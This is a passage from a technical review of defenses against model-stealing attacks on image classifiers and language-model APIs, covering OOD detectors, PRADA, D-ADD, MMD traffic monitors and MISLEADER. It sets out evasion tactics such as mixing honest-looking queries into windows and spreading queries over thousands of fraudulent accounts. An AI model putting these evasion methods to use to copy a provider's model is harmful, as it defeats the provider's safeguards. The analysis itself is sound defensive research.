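If the 34% is a miss rate, as Mei and colleagues define it, a thief who sends 50,000 queries gets about 17,000 true labels and 33,000 false ones. At the 58% miss rate for honest customers with STL-10 photographs, the thief gets 29,000 true labels. The true labels aren't a random sample, because MSP passes the pictures that the target classifies most confidently.

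The thief can also send more queries. If the detector misses 34% of them, he needs about 147,000 queries to collect 50,000 true labels. At one to two dollars per thousand, the extra 97,000 queries cost him roughly $100 to $200. Unless he could tell the false labels from the true ones, he would have to train on both.

For honest customers, much depends on how rare attacks are. Take 100,000 queries, of which 1% come from a thief. A detector with a 34% miss rate and 5% false alarms flags 660 of the 1,000 attack queries and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. About 88% of the flagged queries are therefore honest. In general, if p is the share of attack queries, m the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate, then:

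honest share of flagged queries = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

The same calculation for the trained classifier of Atli and colleagues gives:

| Target's task | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries flagged | Honest share of flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 960 | 3,960 | 80% |
| Bird species | 930 | 6,930 | 88% |
| Everyday objects | 630 | 43,560 | 99% |

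Even the best detector in the study would cause one honest query to get a misleading label for every attack query it caught. If attacks made up 10% of the traffic, honest queries would be about 8% of those flagged by the retina detector, but a service under such a heavy attack might notice it without a detector.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest customer who sends 20 pictures has a 64% chance that the detector flags at least one, if the errors are independent.

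With MSP, though, many of these customers would have received a wrong answer even without the defense. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that MSP separated outside pictures from honest ones with an average AUROC of 90.7% when the classifier got the honest pictures right, but only 67.7% when it got them wrong. MSP is therefore more likely to raise a false alarm on a picture that the target misclassifies. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples showed a much smaller difference, 89.1% against 84.0%, so its false alarms would spoil more correct answers.

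### Outside pictures that closely resemble the training data

Researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) data near-OOD when it resembles the training data and far-OOD when it doesn't. *COOkeD* (2025) notes that far-OOD datasets usually differ in style and quality as well as content, which makes them easier to detect. An attacker has good reason to send near-OOD images, because they tend to produce better clones.

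Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier have a basic limitation, because the classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a classifier to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

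Confidence can fail too. Another of their networks, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it classified real trucks. Honest pictures can also get low confidence, for example when a photograph shows two objects from the classifier's list. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three outside datasets, Li and colleagues found that MSP missed 66.5% of outside pictures on average when 95% of honest ones passed.

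Newer networks and detectors have not solved the problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a very hard test built from mistakes in ImageNet. The test's 655 pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, but human experts confirmed that they belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet had labeled as an electric ray.

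The researchers paired eight conventional classifiers with 21 detectors. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best pair missed 64.4% of the pictures. Models that match images with text did better when the researchers gave them long lists of things outside the 1,000 classes, but even the best missed about 51%. A thief's collection would contain many easier pictures. On 14 other outside datasets, one strong classifier missed between 1.2% and 48.2%. However, the researchers picked the best detector for each dataset after seeing the results, which no defender can do.

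When the image-text models were also given the names of the classes that the outside pictures showed, the best model's miss rate fell to 6%. The model could evidently recognize the differences with those names, but a defender doesn't know what a thief will send.

Results on the small photographs common in model-stealing research are somewhat better. *DUO* (2026) scores pictures with a diffusion model. It was tested with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in turn as the training data, and with the other CIFAR set and TinyImageNet as the outside data. Its average AUROC was 83.5%, compared with 79.4% for the next-best method. At 83.5%, a randomly chosen outside picture still looks less suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one about one time in six.

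It is also hard to know in advance which detector to choose. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same ImageNet network, each trained differently, and none was always best. Near-OOD data were the hardest to detect. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in detection results, and the pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%. Among versions more accurate than the standard network, detection got slightly worse on average as accuracy rose. An owner who retrains the classifier to improve its accuracy should therefore test the detector again.

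The choice of network can affect detection even for simple pictures. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, a 2026 comparison of image-text models, tested a confidence-based detector with MNIST digits as the honest pictures and letters from notMNIST as the outside ones. The detector missed 10.3% of the letters with one model and 80.1% with another.

Some bad results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test in which the supposedly unfamiliar class had been in the model's training data. Removing the class from training raised the AUROC from 32.6%, which is worse than chance, to 91.1%. But when the researchers checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for signs of this flaw, they found them in only one pair, which they had expected to be hard anyway. The flaw therefore can't explain most of the weak results on standard near-OOD tests.

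### Honest pictures that have merely changed

An honest customer may send a picture that looks unfamiliar but shows a familiar class, such as a husky in fog, and is paying for the correct label. Researchers call such a change in appearance a covariate shift, and a change to new classes a semantic shift. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a "full-spectrum" test that counts shifted pictures of familiar classes as in-distribution. This test is closer to what a defense that returns misleading labels needs than the usual test, which includes only ordinary honest pictures.

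Detectors can do very badly when the honest pictures are unusual and the out-of-distribution ones are ordinary. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used sketches, artworks and other unusual versions of ImageNet classes as the honest pictures, and ImageNet photographs of other classes as the out-of-distribution ones. The energy score reached an AUROC of 59.4% and ODIN 58.0%, both close to chance. The paper's own method reached about 80%, but it processes only about one picture per second, compared with 89 for a simple confidence-based detector. A faster version of the method scored 68.3%.

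Training the classifier with outlier exposure, as adaptive misinformation does, can give these customers worse answers even if the detector never flags them. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way and found that it detected most kinds of unfamiliar objects better, but its accuracy on shifted pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10% compared with ordinary training.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes to an image leave a classifier unable to answer reliably, even when the correct class is one of its options. In medical imaging, artifacts can spoil a scan, and hospitals can seldom collect training data that cover all of them. The safe response is to flag such a scan and discard the classifier's prediction, but a defense that returns misleading labels would give the hospital a false diagnosis.

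*SABRE* (2026) found that several detectors that worked on natural photographs scored in-distribution tissue images as more suspicious than real outliers. A service that relied on one of these detectors would be more likely to give misleading labels to honest medical customers than to attackers.

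## Does it help to judge accounts instead of single queries?

A thief has to send thousands of queries, so a detector can score many of them together and judge the sender correctly even if it often misjudges single pictures. MSP gave a CIFAR-100 photograph a more suspicious score than an honest CIFAR-10 photograph about 89% of the time. If the two groups' scores roughly follow normal curves of equal width, averaging the scores of eight pictures from the same sender raises that figure above 99.9%, because the random errors partly cancel.

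Averaging removes only random errors, though. A customer with a poor camera keeps sending blurred pictures, so a longer record only strengthens the false evidence that they are an attacker. Flagging the whole account also harms the customer more than misjudging single queries, because the service then gives false answers to their clear pictures as well as their blurred ones.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

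In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) describe a detector that measures how far apart an account's pictures are and ignores what they show. For each new picture, the service records the distance to the closest of the account's earlier pictures that the target put in the same class. To save work, it skips earlier pictures that were nearly duplicates. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops the extreme ones and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when the values follow a normal curve. The service flags the account if the statistic is below a threshold such as 0.95.

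This works because the distances between ordinary pictures roughly follow a normal curve, while those between artificial ones often don't. JBDA moves every pixel by the same small step, so many of its distances are almost identical and form a spike. PRADA flagged JBDA after 120 queries to a digit classifier and 430 to a traffic-sign classifier, almost as soon as the attack switched from real examples to altered copies, and raised no false alarms at those settings. To catch another attack on the traffic-sign classifier, Juuti and colleagues needed a stricter threshold, which often raised false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached.

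An attacker who knows about PRADA can send extra queries so that the distances between queries fit a normal curve. The researchers estimated that hiding 1,600 JBDA queries to the digit classifier would take at least 14,274 dummy queries. They calculated the distances those queries would need but did not find an easy way to make images with those distances.

Knockoff Nets doesn't need any such disguise, because its photographs all come from one collection and the distances between them look much like those between an honest customer's photographs. *D-ADD* compares the two sets of distances for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and finds that their Shapiro–Wilk scores differ only slightly. Mixing 10% to 30% of CIFAR-10 pictures into a stream of CIFAR-100 pictures hardly changes the curve of distances either. PRADA's own tests hint at the problem, since one of the simulated "honest" customers sent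 random pixels and PRADA did not flag them.

### D-ADD and the training data

Mei and colleagues' defense, D-ADD, also keeps a record of each account, but compares it with the training data. It assumes that honest queries are, overall, more similar to the training data than attack queries are, and that the target's encoder (the part of the network that turns a picture into features) captures the difference. This is a weaker assumption than that every attack query is OOD, because some honest pictures can look strange and some attack pictures can look ordinary, as long as the two groups differ as a whole.

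Before opening the service, the defender runs the training pictures through the encoder and computes the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of the features for each class c. D-ADD treats each class as a normal distribution with these parameters. While the service runs, it keeps a sliding window with the features of each account's last N queries. It sorts them by predicted class, computes the mean m_c and covariance S_c of each group, and measures the squared Fréchet distance between the group and the training data:

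d_c = ‖μ_c − m_c‖² + tr(Σ_c + S_c − 2(Σ_c S_c)^½)

The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spreads. If each picture had only one feature, the formula would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the training huskies average 10 on that feature, with a standard deviation of 2. An account whose "huskies" average 11 with a standard deviation of 2 gets a distance of 1. An account whose "huskies" average 10 with a standard deviation of 5 gets a distance of 9, even though its average matches the training average.

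The account's score weights each distance by that class's share of the window, where n_c is the number of pictures in class c:

score = Σ (n_c / N) · d_c

If six of eight pictures are "huskies" at distance 1 and two are "beagles" at distance 9, the score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. When the score passes the threshold, the service returns a random label.

Comparing queries with the training data class by class protects customers with narrow interests. A husky breeder's pictures differ from the training set as a whole but resemble its huskies. Mei and colleagues found that a version using one distribution for all classes did poorly when honest customers sent queries from only a few classes.

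D-ADD needs no outliers or retraining. It adds less than 5 milliseconds per query. Each account's window of 64 queries takes 64 kilobytes, so one gigabyte is enough for 16,384 accounts.

### How well D-ADD works

The table shows the AUROC of PRADA and of D-ADD's detector, with the detector's window size in brackets:

| Honest queries | Attack queries | PRADA | D-ADD's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
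| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 63.0% | 100% (8) |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.8% | 100% (8) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 97.9% (256) |
| Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 97.5% | 99.97% (32) |
| USPS, sent to the MNIST classifier | FashionMNIST | 34.8% | 98.1% (16) |
| STL-10, sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 | 91.3% | 99.8% (16) |

With a window of only eight pictures, the detector separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 perfectly. In the reverse case, even a window of 256 pictures did not separate the two sets completely. The detector also did well when honest users' pictures came from a different source than the training data, a case that single-query detectors handled much worse.

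It isn't clear how much of this success comes from the Fréchet distance. Mei and colleagues gave their detector a whole window but gave MSP and the energy score one picture at a time. By the rough calculation at the start of this section, averaging MSP over eight pictures would also separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 almost perfectly, and would reach about 98% in the reverse case. A window of eight is also too small to measure spread well, because most of the ten classes will have one picture in it or none. For a class with one picture, the Fréchet distance is the squared distance to the class average plus a constant.

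Against three attacks, D-ADD reduced clones to about the level of guessing. Each cell gives clone accuracy without and with the defense:

| Target's task | Knockoff Nets, soft labels | DFME, soft labels | DFMS, hard labels | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.23% → 12.08% | 98.85% → 10.28% | 97.95% → 10.12% | 10% |
| FashionMNIST | 48.67% → 10.15% | 87.51% → 10.23% | 73.78% → 10.34% | 10% |
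| CIFAR-10 | 87.11% → 10.29% | 91.12% → 10.46% | 89.01% → 10.86% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.31% → 5.22% | 52.27% → 1.13% | 68.71% → 1.30% | 1% |
| Flowers-17 | 82.35% → 5.88% | 64.12% → 5.93% | 67.05% → 5.67% | 5.9% |

These results follow almost directly from the detection results. If the service flags every window of a thief's queries, the thief gets only random labels, soft or hard, and can learn nothing from them. The Knockoff Nets clone of the CIFAR-100 classifier did better than guessing, probably because detection was imperfect there.

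Benign accuracy fell by 0.09 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and not at all on the other tasks. But the researchers measured this accuracy on test pictures from the same collections as the training data. They did not report how many wrong answers customers with STL-10 or USPS pictures would get.

The same results table lists older defenses, and those columns are misleading. On CIFAR-100, it shows an undefended Knockoff Nets clone at 49.31% and a clone of a service with adaptive misinformation at 51.0%, which makes the defense appear to have helped the thief. The 51.0% matches the figure that Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2021, when their own undefended clone reached 53.0%. Mei and colleagues evidently set older results beside undefended clones that they had trained themselves. On Flowers-17, this mismatch exaggerates the benefit of adaptive misinformation. The drop appears to be 55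 points (82.35% to 27.2%) but was 43 points in the original experiment (69.9% to 27.2%). In the Knockoff Nets columns, only D-ADD's own results have a matching undefended clone, so readers can't tell from the table exactly how far it outperforms the older defenses.

### Mixing in honest-looking pictures

An attacker who knows about the window can try to make it look honest. Mei and colleagues tested a thief who had some ID pictures and spread them evenly among his surrogate pictures, so that they made up at most 10% of each window of 64 (1% for the two easiest tasks). They compared his clone with one trained only on the ID pictures:

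| Target's task | ID pictures | Mixed queries, no defense | Mixed queries, D-ADD | ID pictures alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 98.58% | 24.83% | 88.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.09% | 10.64% | 35.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.27% | 25.88% | 70.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.71% | 9.35% | 36.59% |
| Flowers-17 | 500 | 85.88% | 15.88% | 61.17% |

Mei and colleagues call the defense robust because mixing gave the thief a worse clone than using the ID pictures alone. That is fair for this particular trick, but it also means that a thief with 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures should send only those, since they look like legitimate queries and would get him a clone with about 71% accuracy. The mixed clone's 25.88% accuracy is also well above guessing, so it must have been trained on some true labels.

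Mei and colleagues argue that a small window makes mixing less useful, and they give a formula for the number of queries that slip through. Suppose a window passes if at least x% of it looks honest, and the thief has H honest-looking pictures. He sends each one followed by M others, where M is 100/x, rounded up, minus 1. Then:

missed queries = N · H if N ≤ M, and (1 + M) · H if N ≥ M + 1

With x = 10, the thief sends nine surrogate pictures after each honest-looking one. If the window holds five queries, an honest-looking picture stays in it for five queries and then drops out, so the service misses five queries in every ten. If it holds ten, it always contains one honest-looking picture, and every query passes. (The second case is exact only when N is a multiple of M + 1. A window of 15 would sometimes contain just one honest-looking picture, which is less than 10%.)

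The formula gives little reason to think that the windows D-ADD uses would help. A window of 64 is short enough to help only if the thief can evade the detector when less than about 1.6% of his pictures look honest. If he needed 25%, he could use his 5,000 ID pictures to get 15,000 surrogate pictures past a window of 64. Much shorter windows would help more but give the detector less evidence.

### Attacks split across accounts

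An attacker can also open more accounts. Juuti and colleagues concede that enough accounts defeat PRADA, which needs more than 100 recorded distances before it tests anything. A Knockoff Nets attacker with 50,000 pictures could avoid the test by spreading them over 500 accounts. D-ADD is harder to evade this way, because each account still fills its window with surrogate pictures. To stay below eight queries per account, the same attacker would need more than 7,000 accounts, and a DFME attacker with 20 million queries would need almost 3 million.

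A serious attacker can get thousands of accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, that attackers had copied its models' behavior through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. With that many accounts, the Knockoff Nets attacker would send about two pictures from each.

*FlowGuard* goes back to judging each query by its content, so the number of accounts the thief has doesn't matter. Adaptive misinformation has the same advantage. But neither defense uses the extra evidence that made D-ADD more accurate.

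Another approach is to link accounts. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes a monitor that estimates how much of a model a group of users could have learned together. In one test, after each user had sent 1,000 queries, the estimate was 28% for one user, 51% for three and 69% for five. Juuti and colleagues point out that such monitoring suits decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, and does not carry over to deep networks. *FDINet* (2023) instead compares accounts in pairs, on the grounds that queries from the same attack distort the target's features in similar ways. A service with 1,000 accounts would have 499,500 pairs to compare, and two honest customers who send similar pictures might also match.

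Pooling queries also creates a privacy risk. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that if a detector checks each query against a log of everyone's queries, an attacker could use the detector's output to learn what other customers sent.

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) makes it harder for a thief to pool outputs from several accounts. It protects encoders sold as a service, which return lists of features instead of class names. The service transforms the features differently for each account, so the thief has to work out how the accounts' outputs correspond before combining them. This is hard to apply to a classifier, because every honest customer who sends a photo of a husky needs the same answer, "husky".

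### Judging all the traffic together

To steal a model from a language-model service, an attacker sends text prompts and trains a smaller model on the replies. Recent work tests whether a provider can judge its traffic in bulk instead of by account.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare each window of 1,500 incoming queries with past honest traffic. An encoder turns each query into a vector, and a function k measures how similar two vectors are. The detector then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose squared value is:

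MMD² = average k within the window + average k within the past traffic − 2 × average k between the two

The result is near zero when both sets come from the same distribution. It grows when queries resemble others in their own set more than they resemble queries in the other set. The provider sets the threshold by comparing batches of queries from honest users with each other, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

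The researchers tested 14 pairings of attack queries with honest ones. The detector flagged every window that consisted entirely of attack queries, and 0.3% of honest windows. The false-alarm rate is this low partly because the detector averages its score over 20 batches of past traffic. With one batch, it flagged 5.3% of honest windows.

Mixing attack queries with other traffic weakens the detector only when the attack makes up a small share of the total. The detector caught all windows with 25% attack queries, 93.7% of those with 10%, and 59.0% of those with 5%. Detection also depends heavily on window size. On five of the pairings, the detector caught 74.4% of windows with 5% attack queries when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. PRADA did badly on text, raising alarms on 51.6% of honest users' streams and 49.0% of attackers'.

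Liu and colleagues also found that the past traffic has to be free of attack queries. When 5% of it came from the attacker, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows, because they no longer matched the past traffic.

Such an alarm is a poor trigger for misleading answers. In a window with 5% attack queries, 1,425 of the 1,500 queries are honest, and the alarm doesn't identify the other 75. The provider would have to investigate further before giving anyone a false answer.

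Two of the detector's three inventors later helped to test it against other attacks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran three query detectors on two attacks. SeqKD draws its prompts from a fixed pool, 80% of which consists of real users' prompts to chatbots. QEDKS starts from a few questions about a subject and generates more with templates and follow-ups. The detectors judged batches of 50 queries:

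| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT (counts pairs of similar queries) | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

The MMD detector caught every batch from one attack and none from the other, SeqKD, although both kinds of batch contained only attack queries. It evidently detects unusual mixes of prompts, and SeqKD's mix is ordinary. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because the test included only four honest batches. A detector that flags half of all honest batches would still flag none of the four about one time in 16.

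Khilar looked for groups of accounts that behave alike, using real chatbot conversations as the honest traffic. The simulated thief controlled 50 accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user's. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught the attack in at most 1% of weeks. The best group detector caught a simple attack in all 17 weeks of the final test, with false alarms in about 2% of cases.

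When the thief replaced half of each account's prompts with ordinary ones, that detector still caught him in 50% to 57% of weeks. It measures how each account's topics differ from the previous month's traffic, and looks for accounts that differ in the same direction. Adding ordinary prompts makes the difference smaller but doesn't change its direction. Two related detectors caught nothing. A small clone learned at most 42% as much from the attacks that escaped every detector as it did from the simple attack.

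These results come from favorable conditions. The thief's accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in the test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that worked. The best detector's success fell from 98% to 32% when the thief increased his activity slowly while the provider was still setting its thresholds. An honest group that ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts set off the same detector every time.

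Khilar also proves a limit on all such detectors. Suppose honest groups that behave exactly like the thief's accounts appear in a fraction π of weeks, independently of the other traffic. A detector with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the thief in at most α/π of weeks. If such groups appear in 20% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the detector catches the thief in at most 5% of weeks.

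Attackers who resell access to a model and keep the replies may come closest to this limit. Anthropic reported one such operation, which forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Khilar did not simulate this case. Because real customers wrote the requests, a detector may find nothing suspicious in the queries themselves.

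## What if the attacker has data like the training data?

An OOD detector can't distinguish an attacker from a paying customer if the attacker's queries resemble the training data. For example, someone trying to copy a dog-breed classifier can send it dog photographs, just as a customer would. This is the main objection to the defenses described so far, and Atli and colleagues raised it in the paper that introduced their own detector.

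They argue that a realistic attacker knows what the service is for and can gather similar unlabeled pictures. The more these pictures resemble the training data, the worse the detector performs. They write that in the worst case, the share of honest queries it recognizes falls to 50%, no better than chance. They consider this limit inherent to every method that detects OOD queries.

### Why detection falls to chance

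Suppose a detector flags a share a of honest queries and a share c of attack queries. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of query is the largest gap between c and a that any rule for judging single queries could produce, so

c ≤ a + TV

If the attack queries follow the same distribution as the honest ones, the total variation distance between them is zero and the detector flags both at the same rate. A service that accepts a 5% false alarm rate then flags 5% of the attacker's queries and answers the other 95% truthfully. To flag half of the attacker's queries, it would have to flag half of its customers' queries too.

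The same inequality limits the AUROC to ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance. When TV is 0.1, no detector that judges queries one at a time can exceed 59.5%.

Judging whole accounts helps only if the thief's queries still differ from honest ones. If the thief draws each picture independently from the honest distribution, a thousand pictures are no more suspicious than one. The same problem arises with language models. Liu and colleagues point out that query detectors have access only to the queries, not to the sender's intent or how he trains his clone.

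The model's owner could still detect the attacker by the number of queries. Atli and colleagues consider charging every customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries, which would make fake accounts expensive but also exclude customers who can't afford it. They expect rate limits and identity checks to slow an attack without preventing it.

### Where the thief gets his pictures

Atli and colleagues list public research datasets, search engines and companies that sell data as places where an attacker could get similar data. Cheng and colleagues note that the owners of large models often train them on public data, which attackers can also collect. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls attacks with the same or similar data "the most straightforward approach to model extraction". This description fits poorly with Kariyappa and Qureshi's observation that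 all existing attacks send OOD queries.

How easily an attacker can find data like the training data depends on the task. Dog photographs are all over the internet, but few people can get scans of a rare disease or pictures of one factory's defective parts.

Image generators may supply some of the data a thief lacks. *Stealix* (2025) gives the example of a classifier of satellite images. A thief who queries it with CIFAR-10 photographs gets a poor clone, and writing good prompts for an image generator by hand is difficult. The attack in *Stealix* needs at least one real, relevant picture to start from, and it uses the target's responses to improve the prompts automatically. False answers might therefore disrupt the attack.

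Researchers seem to have rarely tested OOD-based defenses against a thief whose data closely resembles the training data. Raj and colleagues did so with medical images, separately protecting their target models with adaptive misinformation at a threshold of 0.7, prediction poisoning, and gradient redirection, which also distorts the probabilities. None of the three defenses consistently lowered clone accuracy across the attacks they tried. When a clone did get worse, the protected service usually got worse too.

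Adaptive misinformation probably failed because the thief's ultrasound frames show the same organ and disease as the training images. The classifier may be confident about many of them, and the defense leaves confident predictions unchanged.

### How much in-distribution pictures help

Shafran and colleagues measured how much an attacker's success depends on having in-distribution data. Their simplest attacker has a random subset of the target's training data, without the labels, and queries the target only with that. They tested this attacker on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

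| Share of the training data the thief holds | CIFAR-10 clone | MNLI clone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target's accuracy, for comparison | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The researchers then let the attacker add queries from other sources until the total matched the size of the full training set. The extra queries helped a lot when the attacker had few training images. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500 images), adding photographs of house numbers brought the clone's accuracy to 75.33%. With 10%, adding random noise images raised it only from 79.21% to 82.56%. With half, no source of extra images added more than about 1.4 points.

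These figures come from a setting that somewhat favors the attacker, because nobody outside the company would normally have its training images. Shafran and colleagues think that other in-distribution images could work equally well, but their main experiments don't test this.

### Taking away the help from other pictures

Extra OOD queries help the attacker only if the target's outputs for them reveal something about its real task. To test this, Shafran and colleagues used a hybrid that returns the target's output unless the target's confidence is below a threshold, in which case it returns the output of the fake classifier described earlier.

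The attacker could send as many extra queries as there were training examples, or 20 million with DFME. The hybrid defense reduced the clone's accuracy to about what the attacker could have achieved with only their in-distribution images, and sometimes lower. Accuracy dropped most for attackers with the least in-distribution data.

The effect was weaker on MNLI when the thief sent Wikipedia sentences or random strings of real words. Shafran and colleagues explain that these queries share many common words with the real data, so the target handles them similarly. So even in this experiment, false answers did less damage when the queries resembled the training data.

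The researchers conclude that an attacker can reduce either the data or the number of queries he needs, but not both. Without in-distribution (ID) data, he needs an enormous number of queries.

The hybrid was also hard on honest users. The experiments used a softmax temperature of 2, which lowers the target's confidence and so flags more queries. The table shows the effect on the CIFAR-10 test pictures:

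| Confidence threshold | Honest queries flagged | Accuracy for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 2.3% |

At the strictest threshold, the service was wrong almost every time. Shafran and colleagues say that they built the hybrid to measure how much attacks rely on OOD answers, not as a defense, so they could use settings that no company would. But this means we can't infer much from the results at high thresholds about what a usable defense could achieve. At those settings, the hybrid may also have mislabeled some of the thief's ID pictures, which would help explain why his clone was sometimes worse than if he had sent no extra queries.

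The temperature used to calculate the service's confidence also strongly affects their estimate of how likely a thief with no knowledge of the data is to find an image that gets a true answer. They make this estimate by counting how many random images the target classifies with over 90% confidence. On CIFAR-10, 0.00001% of random images passed that threshold at a temperature of 2, compared with 59% at the usual temperature of 1.

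### Is the thief only buying labels?

Shafran and colleagues also argue that model stealing is less of a threat than it seems, because ID data is important to the attack. An attacker who already has pictures like the training data gets only labels from the target model, and he could pay someone else to label them.

Clones trained on the same pictures were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed whether their labels were the target's probabilities, its top class, or the true labels from the dataset. The target's probabilities gave a small advantage only when the attacker had few pictures, such as 5% of the training set.

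They support this by arguing that a thief wouldn't need the target if he could judge how likely any picture is to occur with any label in the target's data, because he could then classify a picture by choosing the most likely label. If he can judge only which pictures belong to the task, he still needs labels for them, which are all the target provides.

A weakness of the experiment, however, is that the attacker sent images from the target's training set. Classifiers usually fit their training images almost perfectly, so the target's answers were bound to be close to the true labels. The CIFAR-10 target mislabels about 4.5% of new images, which would probably make little difference, but a less accurate target would give the attacker more wrong labels.

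### What the labels cost

Shafran and colleagues estimate that labeling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost $2,000 through Google's labeling service or $2,400 through Amazon's. They treat the pictures themselves as practically free, since anyone can gather photographs of animals and vehicles from the internet. In their account, stealing makes sense only if it costs less than building the model:

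n_thief × (price per answer + cost per picture) < n_owner × (price per label + cost per picture)

Here n_thief is the number of queries and n_owner is the number of pictures that the owner had to label. A DFME attack with 20 million queries breaks even with Amazon's $2,400 if each answer costs $0.00012. A thief with 3,000 in-distribution pictures could pay up to $0.80 per answer and still break even.

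The second figure overstates how good a bargain stealing is, because the thief gets a worse model for his money. A clone trained on 5,000 pictures reached only 79.21%, and one trained on 3,000 would presumably score lower.

The attacker may be getting only a labeling service from the target, so the more useful comparison is with other sources of labels. Having people label pictures through Amazon works out at $0.04 per picture, while the target charges $0.001 to $0.002 per answer at the image-service prices quoted earlier. Labels for 50,000 pictures would then cost $2,000 from Amazon and $50 to $100 from the target, which makes the target 20 to 40 times cheaper.

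For CIFAR-10, the saving hardly matters, because few companies would risk a lawsuit to save $2,000. It matters much more when labels require an expert, and Shafran and colleagues name medical data as a likely exception to their argument.

### When only experts can label the data

In the gallbladder example of Raj and colleagues, the owners trained their classifier on 1,255 ultrasound images from 218 patients. The thief had the classifier label 5,000 frames from 64 public videos. A radiologist would need 83 hours to label those frames at one minute each.

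The best clone recognized 90% of the cancers in the test, close to the target's 93% and well above the two radiologists' 71% and 73%. But it wrongly reported cancer in 24% of the images without cancer, compared with 10% for the target and 13% and 19% for the radiologists. The test also seems to have included only 122 images, since the reported accuracies match whole numbers of images out of 122. The clone's 7-point lead in accuracy over the better radiologist would then correspond to only eight or nine images.

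The thief probably needed the target less than the experiment suggests. The public videos came with labels for whether they showed a malignant tumor, which the researchers deliberately ignored. A thief who only wanted to detect cancer could have trained on those labels without querying the target. Comparing a clone trained on those labels with one trained on the target's answers would show how much the answers helped.

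Still, the labeling argument does little to reassure the owner of a medical classifier. Expert labels may be most of what the owner paid for, and a thief with unlabeled scans can have the model label them for the price of one query each.

### MISLEADER

Cheng and colleagues respond to the objection by giving up on detection. Their defense, MISLEADER, handles every query in the same way. The owner replaces the original classifier with new networks trained to be accurate but hard to imitate. The training objective for each new network d is

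min over d, max over f′ of: E_P[L(f(x), d(x))] − λ · E_P̃[L(f′(x), d(x))]

f is the original target, and f′ is a clone that the defender trains as a stand-in for the thief's. P is the training data, and P̃ contains the same pictures after random cropping, flipping, distortion, color changes or grayscale conversion. The first term measures how far d's answers are from f's on the unaltered pictures, and the second measures how badly f′ imitates d on the altered ones. In alternating steps, f′ learns to copy d, and then d changes to become harder to copy while staying close to f. The weight λ, which the researchers kept between 0.001 and 0.1, sets how much the second term counts.

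The defender trains three such networks with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities. In tests on single networks, a clone did best when it had the same architecture as the network it was copying, so averaging three leaves the attacker with no single architecture to match.

The table shows the results for clones with a ResNet architecture:

| Target's task | Attack | Clone, no defense | Clone, MISLEADER |
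|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DFME, soft labels | 87.36% | 40.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFMS, hard labels | 84.67% | 71.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME, soft labels | 58.72% | 15.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | DFMS, hard labels | 72.57% | 55.82% |

On CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy fell 47 points with soft labels but only 14 with hard labels. In the hard-label comparison, the best earlier defense had already limited the clone to 73.93% accuracy, and MISLEADER lowered that by about 3 points.

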